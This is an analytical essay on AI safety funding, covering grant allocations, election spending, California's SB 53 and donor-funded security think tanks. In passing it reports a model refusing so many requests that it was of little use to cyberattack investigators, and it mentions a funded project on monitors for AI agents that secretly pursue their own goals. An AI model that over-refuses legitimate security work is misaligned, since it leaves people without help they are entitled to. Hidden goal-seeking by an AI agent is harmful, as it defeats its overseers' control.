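| Source of the recommendation | SFF's estimate | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $31.22M | 49% |
| Main Track | $10–20M | $13.49M | 21% |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $8.02M | 13% |
| Averaged recommender | none given | $10.40M | 16% |

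The "averaged recommender" is SFF's software, which averages all the evaluators' estimates with equal weight and makes recommendations from the result. There were six Main evaluators and three in each of the other tracks, so a quarter of the weight comes from people chosen for their interest in fairness. Crediting them with a quarter of the $10.40 million would bring the fairness total to $10.62 million, or 17%. This allocation is rough, because a grant may be recommended on the average even if no fairness evaluator wanted it.

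The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often grants more than it estimates. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the first round of 2023 paid out $21 million against an estimate of $10 million, so a small planned budget did little to limit fairness grants. In 2025 the Fairness Track was the only one to come in below its estimate, at $1.80 million against $2–4 million, while the Freedom Track exceeded its estimate more than threefold. The fairness evaluators may have seen few applications they liked, or Tallinn may have trusted them less. The funder decides how far to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

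In SFF's 2025 round, applicants could mark their work as relevant to fairness, freedom or both. Applications marked for fairness, including those marked for both, received $14.3 million, or 42% of the round, yet the fairness evaluators recommended only 5% of it. A critic could cite the 5% and a defender the 42%. SFF warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions between tracks meant less.

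The recipients are more informative. These were the largest 2025 recommendations from the fairness evaluators:

- GovAI, a research center that advises governments and companies, $318,000
- AI & Democracy Foundation, $195,000
- FAR AI, a technical safety laboratory, $170,000
- Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, $170,000
- Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, $154,000

About 41% of the track's money went to GovAI, the Oxford initiative, a Berkeley research collaboration and a technical standards group. Some went to groups outside the usual circle, including $79,000 for ILINA, an AI safety program in Kenya. The Cornell laboratory studies fairness in the sense that AI ethics researchers use. But the track funded little work on questions such as how AI will affect warehouse pay.

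The Freedom Track's grants are odder. Its evaluators recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, almost all of the $1,607,000 it was due to receive. They recommended $749,000 for RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, and $689,000 for ACS Research, Jan Kulveit's group, whose work on gradual disempowerment fits the track closely. They recommended $6,000 for Forethought, which studies how AI could help someone stage a coup and which got $103,000 overall. Forethought may have needed little or had plenty of money from elsewhere, but one would expect a track with this name to give it much more.

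Some of those who judge the grants also receive them. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two of SFF's six Main Track evaluators in 2025, run MIRI. Their track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, so there is no sign that they steered money to it. In 2026 SFF also asked a panel of nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. Three of the four it has named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were 2025 recipients. This fits the prediction that donors select people from a small circle, though almost any specialist field reviews its own members this way.

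Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers the process, acknowledged that some applications recommended by evaluators in 2026 did not go forward. His company doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. That standard could exclude threats of violence, which the company also mentions, but a union leader who uses harsh language might worry about being excluded too.

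### How little reaches labor and the public

SFF listed no union or workers' organization among its 2025 recipients. The four groups whose work comes closest to democratic control are the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Plurality Institute and the Odyssean Institute. Together they were due $523,000, about 1.5% of the round. Even that figure overstates the funding for democratic control, because the groups mostly study or design ways to collect public views, and none of the grants would force a company or government to follow those views.

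Other AI safety funders come close to these subjects but don't quite address them. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, lists concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on society among its interests. It has €50 million to spend on all its topics over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The Future of Life Institute gave $7.08 million in eight grants for 2025, including $1 million to HITRECORD, a creative media company. It also funds online creators, and recently told them it would favor material on the industry's "race-to-replace". This public advocacy about lost jobs is at least closer to ordinary workers' concerns than most of the field's output.

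In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offer around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can shape AI. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis argues that AI is more likely to benefit people broadly if a wider range of democratic countries helps shape it. This would redistribute power among governments, but Canadian officials who gained influence over AI companies, for example, might not share it with Canadian voters.

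Perhaps few labor groups ask for money, but most of these donors make it hard to ask. According to Manifund's table, the funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total, and few of the largest grants begin with an application. Coefficient finds most grants through its own research, although it publishes calls for particular kinds of work. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. SFF is more open. A labor scholar without friends in the field can apply, but normally has to win a preliminary grant from one of about 40 trusted people before the main evaluators must consider the application.

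The claim that labor and democratic control get little money from AI safety donors is therefore well supported. The exact share can't be calculated without Coefficient's private grants, but a great many of those would have to go to these areas to change that conclusion. Raising labor, distribution and democratic control to even 10% of Coefficient's reported 2025 total would take about $41 million.

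### Foundations with other priorities

Humanity AI, a group of American foundations that includes the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, has promised money for much of what the critics want. It plans to spend $500 million over five years on areas including democracy, education, culture, security, and work and the economy. Ford had made inequality the focus of its giving long before ChatGPT. Omidyar's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, so donors who made their fortunes in technology do not always prefer technical fixes.

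Spread evenly, the promise is worth $100 million a year, a little over a quarter of Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 and a tenth of what it expects to spend in 2026. An equal split among the five subjects would give work and the economy $20 million a year, enough for a real field but a small one next to alignment. The promise also gives the donors' neglectedness argument some support, since another funder has at least promised money for these subjects, though $20 million a year hardly makes a subject crowded.

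These foundations sometimes fund AI safety themselves, and their grant labels should be read as carefully as SFF's. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists together to discuss how to reduce AI risks. Packard filed the 2025 grant of $300,000 under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant of $150,000 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A search for democracy funding would find only the later grant, although both support the same meetings of experts.

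Packard and Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies set up through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. One project builds monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and another detects biological threats designed to resemble natural proteins. Both projects are technical. Foundations with a broad social mission, such as Packard, evidently see some value in this work, so effective altruists are not the only people who fund technical safety.

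### Promises and payments

Many of the largest figures in this debate are for money that has not been paid out yet. Humanity AI's $500 million is a five-year plan. Manifund cites a report that by late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs, including the economic one, but had paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements rather than payments.

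SFF's totals need the same correction. In 2025, $9.71 million of its $34.33 million, or 28%, consisted of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give. These pledges made up nearly all of some recipients' totals, including $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000 and $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. They are meant to bring in new donors and make recipients less dependent on Tallinn, which partly answers the worry about his power. But an organization that can't find other donors will get much less than its listed total.

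The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund's author found no sign that the money had materialized, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Nvidia recently promised a larger amount to British safety research, $250 million over five years by its own valuation. It will provide this as computing power, which a laboratory can use for experiments but a union can't use to pay an organizer.

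## Expert policy work or public campaigning

Until recently, AI safety donors who wanted to influence policy mostly paid people to persuade officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that excluded the public by design and relied on long blog posts, closed-door meetings and money. In 2026 the field's supporters also put tens of millions of dollars into advertising and elections, some of it from Anthropic and its staff.

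### The case for working behind the scenes

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, has argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, the companies' own safety policies, and export limits on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Public protest can't produce the detailed rules a code of practice needs, such as which tests a company must run and when.

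He considers the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risks, and he wants people who expect disaster to say so publicly, loudly and often. But he thought argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and while AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had killed few people.

His list of successes can't show that quiet work is the better investment. Donors had for years funded quiet work and very little campaigning, so most of the successes would come from quiet work even if campaigning achieved more per dollar. Some of the items are company policies that no law enforced when the companies adopted them, and nothing on the list concerns wages, layoffs or the monitoring of workers.

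The commentator Anton Leicht goes further and rejects a popular movement. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also fears that a movement trying to address everyone's complaints would drop extinction risk, because the demands that draw a crowd, such as a ban on new data centers, may not make good policy.

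Some of the risks of public campaigning have already appeared on a small scale. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house, and reporters found that he had posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

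### The case for a wider movement

Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that the organized groups that take part will shape them. He doesn't think the AI safety movement can ever match the industry's money and influence on its own. He thinks it needs allies who have power over companies as customers, workers and voters, and he expects those people to protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers before they protest about extinction.

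Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a program for people who make online videos about AI safety, complains that the field rarely tries anything without firm proof that it will work. Public organizing can hardly produce that proof until someone funds it. When researchers earlier asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, being too insular was among the most common answers.

Some people in the field complain that Open Philanthropy not only neglected public work but also made it harder to campaign for AI safety laws, because it feared the effect on Anthropic. The complaint has circulated mostly second-hand, and one person who repeated it had to ask others for specific cases. It doesn't apply to every donor, since Tallinn's fund has supported groups that want to restrict AI, including MIRI.

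The movement is still small. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The low turnout could be the result of years without funding, or few people may be willing to march about superintelligence. Publicity alone evidently doesn't create an audience, since *The AI Doc*, a well-reviewed documentary, took only about $713,000 at the US box office.

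### Who paid for campaigns in 2026

Public First is the largest political network supporting stricter AI rules. Its parent organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it can keep most of its donors' names private. It is tied to three super PACs (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). At the end of June, it said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

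Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that the group may not use either gift to influence an election. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates.

| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | over $63M | 2026 midterm elections |
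| Leading the Future | at least $54M | 2026 midterm elections |
| Anthropic, through Public First Action | $40M | Public education and policy work |
| Future of Life Institute | up to $8M | Advertising, starting in five states |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0.3M | Political advocacy in 2025 |

The election totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First's total is its own count. Leading the Future is a super PAC network that AI executives and investors fund to win lighter rules, and its spending gives an idea of what a large campaign costs. The safety side apparently outspent it. A count cited by Fortune (2026) already had "pro-safety" groups ahead by June, with nearly $28 million to the "pro-innovation" groups' $22 million. But the AI industry spends more on lobbying. One safety advocate puts its federal lobbying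 in 2025 at $105 million, about 340 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent that year.

Public First's $63 million for one election season is also large compared with spending on expert policy work. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, may have spent no more than $58 million on governance grants in all of 2025. Claims that the field spends nothing on public persuasion are out of date.

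It is much harder to say whether the usual AI safety donors paid for this. Since Public First could not use Anthropic's gifts on elections, the $63 million must have come from others. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Axios reports that Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that one of the super PACs raised in the second quarter. But Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, found that the parent group had not disclosed its other backers, so the project's records can't show how much, if anything, Moskovitz or Tallinn gave.

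Most election money also pays for something other than organizing. The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic primary in New York, where Public First supported Alex Bores, an architect of the state's AI law, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost. That money could have paid more than 200 organizers $100,000 each for a year. Neither network tried very hard to win over voters in November. Sledge calculates that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

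The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has tried to reach the public directly. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced ads in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign could cost more than the $7.08 million FLI gave in grants for 2025. Cardinal & Pine (2026) put the North Carolina share at $1.2 million. The ads praise the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care". FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, warned that AI was already erasing jobs.

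FLI is best known for its warnings about superintelligence, but its campaign focuses on concerns that matter more to voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. A skeptic could say FLI is using workers' fears for its own cause, because the campaign asks for "common-sense safety standards", which might do nothing for a worker whose employer replaces her with a perfectly safe system.

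These totals leave out smaller campaigners. Manifund lists funders but no budgets for ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode. ControlAI presses lawmakers to restrict superintelligence. Encode, which began as a youth organization, helped pass a law.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 followed the failure of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend something workable. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the new bill as a way to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Encode AI (2025) said that amendments in July 2025 drew on the experts' recommendations. Muehlhauser's kind of quiet work therefore shaped the text, but making the commitments binding took a politician and a public campaign.

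California Legislature (2025) names three sponsors, which in California means groups that help write a bill and find votes for it. Two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, work on AI safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, is an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for a guaranteed income. No union sponsored the bill, but by September the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed labor among its supporters, along with civil society, AI safety groups and Anthropic, which KQED (2025) identified as the first large AI company to back it. The committee's earlier analysis had listed TechEquity Action. Bill analyses name sponsors and supporters but not their funders, so they can't show which donors paid for the campaign.

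The law makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The law protects employees who report serious risks. It also requires the state to set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but doesn't provide the cluster itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described CalCompute as a way to counter unequal access to the machinery of AI, and it is the closest the law comes to sharing ownership.

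LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the law adds a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. The chapter protects an engineer who reports that her company hid a dangerous test result, but it does nothing for an office worker whose employer uses a chatbot to cut her hours. Late amendments narrowed the law further. Legislators took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, which would exclude, for example, a tester whom an outside firm employs. They also barred local governments from regulating frontier models.

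They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, Governor Newsom's office (2025) promised that the law would both boost innovation and protect the public, which is very close to what Giridharadas means by a win-win. But the sponsors had supported an earlier version that covered contractors, and SB 1047 would have required more of companies. The cuts are therefore better evidence of what could pass in Sacramento than of what donors wanted.

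### Who began the alliances with unions

Unions have acted on AI without waiting for AI safety groups to take up the issue. Tech Policy Press reports that several lobbied against a federal proposal to stop states from enforcing AI rules. The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, began its own "Workers First Initiative on AI", which calls for good union jobs and strong workers' rights. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (April 2026) described the Teamsters' president asking for a human safety driver in every robotaxi.

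FLI began the widest alliance. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel for a secret meeting, and none of them knew who else was coming, according to a Verge article excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The attendees included union representatives, church leaders and conservative academics. FLI wrote the preamble to the agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), which warned of a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decision-making roles.

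*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the supporters of the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration. The declaration's 33 principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot and criminal liability for some executives, and one of its five themes is avoiding the concentration of power. That brings it closer to the critics' agenda than most AI safety documents, though spreading power among more companies would not necessarily give their employees any of it.

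Labor groups led a second alliance. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) contains a letter that the institute organized with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The letter calls for a federal law centered on workers' rights and jobs that would let states go further. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies for AI rules, signed the letter. FLI added its name after the organizers had sent it to Congress.

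FLI may have signed late for reasons other than reluctance, but the order of signing shows who set the terms. The labor-led letter calls for workplace protections, whereas FLI's declaration treats jobs as part of a larger argument about human control. Signing a letter takes little effort, and neither document commits a donor to funding a union's work.

Election spending may matter more to this relationship than either document. The letter asked the new House Democratic Commission on AI to give weight to members who understand workers' needs. One of its chairs, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, had just survived a primary challenge from Nida Allam, a progressive. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that a Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million helping Foushee. She promises transparency and technical standards for AI, which Public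 First wants. It is unclear whether workers would have done better with Allam, but safety donors had helped keep in office a chair of the commission the unions were lobbying.

### Support for rules, and how much voters care

Campaigners on both sides cite polls. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February and found that more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI systems. FLI paid for the poll, which was about its own principles and asked people to choose between opposing statements, so the result depends heavily on how the opposing view was worded. Still, the labor-led letter cites polling that found smaller majorities in both parties, with 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanting new rules to protect society.

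AI may not decide many people's votes. The Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) showed 3,429 registered voters of all ages pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. Cost of living won 84% of its comparisons and AI won 24%, against an average of about 50%. This doesn't mean that only 24% of voters care about AI, since a voter who cares a good deal about it could still choose cost of living when shown both.

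Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for the two biggest issues facing the country. Cost of living again came first, with 46% putting it in their top two, compared with 29% for political corruption.

Exit polls in November looked quite different. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. Opinion may have changed between spring and November, after months of hacks and fights over data centers, but the polls also asked different questions. Someone angry about a data center's effect on her electricity bill would probably have chosen "cost of living" in the Yale poll but could say "AI and data centers" in the exit poll. Voters could also call several issues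 major factors in the exit poll, while in the Yale poll they had to choose between issues.

These numbers are consistent with both sides of the strategic argument. Leicht is right that support for regulation is broad and shallow, so experts can use it without a movement. McCoy is also right that shallow support won't worry a senator, and that support is deeper when the issue is people's jobs and bills.

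### Whether paid campaigning is democratic

Paying to persuade voters is, in one sense, more democratic than paying to persuade officials, because voters can say no. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million on him, and seven of the 17 congressional candidates the group backed did not win. If safety donors had stayed out of elections, the industry's spending would have gone unopposed, and it is hard to see how that would have given the public more power.

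But Reich and Saunders-Hastings's objection to large gifts also applies here. A few rich people decided that AI rules deserved $63 million of advertising in 2026, and voters who cared more about rent had no comparable sum to spend on advertising about it. Secrecy makes this worse, because a voter who sees an advertisement from a group with a name like Public First can't easily learn that people at an AI company helped pay for it.

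Whether a campaign leaves behind a group that its members control matters at least as much. Union members elect their leaders and pay dues, so they can change what the union asks for. Someone in Iowa who watches an FLI advertisement can call her legislator but can't change FLI's demands. A donor who wanted to give her that power could fund a local group and let its members choose its goals. Tuna and Moskovitz came close to this with their grants to Fed Up, the Federal Reserve campaign.

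The members of such a group might well choose a ban on data centers or higher severance pay, and never mention extinction. Leicht warns about this outcome, and a donor who thinks extinction is the main danger has a real reason not to fund it, but it is also what would happen if the public were actually in charge of the campaign.

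## National security framing in donor-funded think tanks and fellowships

AI safety's largest donor was paying for advice to Washington officials who deal with China, weapons and export licenses years before AI safety groups advertised in Iowa. Many of the advisers had worked in defense or intelligence, and they treated AI largely as a national security issue.

### What a security framing is

A security framing presents AI as an area of competition between states and a source of new weapons. Its usual subjects are rivalry with China, export controls on chips, the use of AI for hacking or making pathogens, and the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The intended readers work at the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of advanced chips.

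Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software as well as a junior programmer. A security analyst will ask whether it could help someone break into a power grid and whether Chinese spies could copy the weights. She might recommend better-guarded data centers and government tests before release. A labor economist will ask how many junior programmers will lose their jobs, and might propose that employers bargain with their staff before using the model. A competition lawyer will ask whether the company's biggest investor also sells it computing power and can shut out rivals. All three could be right, but a think tank full of former intelligence officers will probably write much more about espionage than about layoffs.

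People use the national security framing to support different policies. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, warns that an opaque government process, and AI companies' overreaction to it, could make American models look unreliable. Customers might then switch to Chinese models and expose themselves to censorship and espionage. The senators also complain that one model refused so many requests that it was of little use to people investigating cyberattacks. They use the rivalry with China to argue against unpredictable restrictions on American AI, whereas supporters of export controls use it to argue for restrictions on chips.

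### CSET and the people who founded it

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $101.9 million in three grants. The first, for $55 million, launched the center in January 2019. Good Ventures records a second grant of $8 million in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a third of $38.9 million that August.

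Open Philanthropy, the donors' adviser, hoped to make security officials less eager for a race. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff complain that these officials are "often overly focused on technological superiority". A country can lead in AI and still have a terrible accident or stumble into a war, and the staff thought that single-minded pursuit of a lead could make both much more likely. They also worried that the center (CSET) might attract regulation too early.

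Of the eight founding staff members of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) whom Open Philanthropy profiled, six had worked for or advised defense, intelligence or homeland security bodies. They included the first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research organization. The other two were Ben Buchanan, who studied cybersecurity and statecraft, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing. None of the profiles mentions experience in labor economics or at a union.

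Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He moved to the White House in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy still gave CSET $38.9 million five months later.

### RAND, CNAS and Eric Schmidt's project

Matheny later became chief executive of RAND, which has advised the US military since the 1940s, and Open Philanthropy began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. Matheny used the first gift, $5.5 million in April 2023, to start a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. By the end of that year RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI risk, according to a 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

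Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a further $2.5 million, and Open Philanthropy lists another $5 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million more for a center on technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* shows that part of a $2.5 million gift in May 2025 paid for a new center on China studies. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million from September 2025 for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. With the earlier gifts, these come to $42 million. Tallinn gave another $1 million through his fund in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

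Donor money is a small part of RAND's income but a large part of its budget for AI. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million, including $82.1 million from the Pentagon and other national security agencies. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show that Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million for all causes across 2023 and 2024, averaging about 4% of RAND's revenue in a typical year. RAND had its security outlook decades before these donors funded it, so they can't have been the source of it. But in the same filings Good Ventures accounts for 79% of all grants to RAND from 2020 to 2024, and RAND acknowledges that donors support much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND formed that center in 2025 by merging a group that studied technology and global competition with one that studied biological threats.

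The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington, has received less. Its early grants were small, such as $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a 2022 grant of $5.1 million over three years for AI policy, and Good Ventures lists a later grant of $8.3 million.

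Eric Schmidt came to the subject through US competition with China. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and on which Matheny also served. When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work, and several of the commission's staff moved there. SCSP mainly aims to keep America ahead of China in technology, so it is a poor example of how AI safety donors think. But it shows that a security framing would have had a wealthy backer in Washington even without Open Philanthropy.

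### Fellows in government offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical expertise to work in government, grew out of the same circle. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot was briefly an OpenAI contractor before helping launch CSET. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that at CSET he found it risky to hire people who understood AI but had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy incubated the program and spent $2.9 million on its 2022 class, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Matheny later joined Horizon's board, and RAND began taking its fellows.

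Horizon fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then spend a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Most earned $105,000 a year in 2023. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge recommends the program in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reports more than 50 placements and that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. By January 2026 Horizon claimed over 150 placements, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*.

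In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes his findings, which included fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two committees that help write AI rules. Critics told Politico they feared this network would focus Congress on long-term risks rather than on rules that would restrict technology companies now.

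Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy a month later that Horizon was independent of Open Philanthropy and took no policy positions. He said that the fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want a specific policy outcome. His examples of fellows' work included equity audits of AI tools and a study of technology infrastructure in Africa. He added that some people who have worked at big AI companies become critical of them.

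Even without instructing its fellows, a fellowship can influence policy through whom it selects. Horizon recruits mainly from AI and biotechnology, so a senator who needs help with AI is more likely to get someone who understands models or pathogens than someone who has negotiated a union contract. That fellow can be entirely independent and still notice technical problems sooner than labor problems.

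The critics Bordelon cites are less convincing when they suggest that the fellows shield companies from regulation. Blumenthal, for example, was promoting licenses for AI developers at the time, which would have restricted them severely. Licenses might also protect big companies from smaller rivals, as Sacks later pointed out, but they are a form of regulation rather than a distraction from it.

Lazzaro calls the influence covert, although Open Philanthropy had advertised for fellows publicly. The later money is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants for 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $14.0 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both run donor-advised funds.

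The fellowships are also cheap compared with corporate lobbying. A dozen salaries of $105,000 cost about $1.3 million a year, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The low cost is an argument for the fellowships if they fill a real gap in expertise, but a reason for concern if they give one donor unusual access to lawmakers.

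### RAND and Biden's order on AI

Section 4 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. That December, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" drafts and had been particularly involved in that section.

RAND acknowledged contributing to Biden's executive order but described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

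Cruz argued in his letter to Matheny that the order included all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified about six weeks before Biden signed the order, so he may have recommended things the White House had already decided to do. Cruz is also a partisan critic who presents the safety tests as a step toward censorship and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Even without his letter, though, RAND's own account shows that an institute with donor money for AI policy helped shape a rule that AI companies had to obey.

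The rule ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two RAND researchers had warned of this in an April 2024 paper, which the Senate Commerce Committee letter quotes, and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

### From CSET to the chip export controls

The best-documented path from donor money to a security rule involves the chip controls of October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips above technical limits, which gave manufacturers a reason to design chips just under them. A year later the government planned to restrict some of those chips too, and to make exporters report shipments of chips they could still sell.

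The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to trace the people involved. Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of CSET's work. Matheny left CSET for the White House and hired Buchanan from CSET under a 1970 law that lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip controls.

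These records show that donors funded the think tank where two future White House officials worked and that one of them helped design the controls, but not that the donors asked for the controls or that Biden would have rejected them otherwise. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the rule came out. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the donors didn't pay for his time in government. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

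Biden's advisers were also extending an approach begun by the first Trump administration, which had restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei by 2020. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first CSET grant, later counted the chip controls among the field's successes, which shows that he approved of the result but not that his grants caused it. CSET most likely helped by giving the government people who already knew the subject, which may have led to the rule being issued sooner or improved its details.

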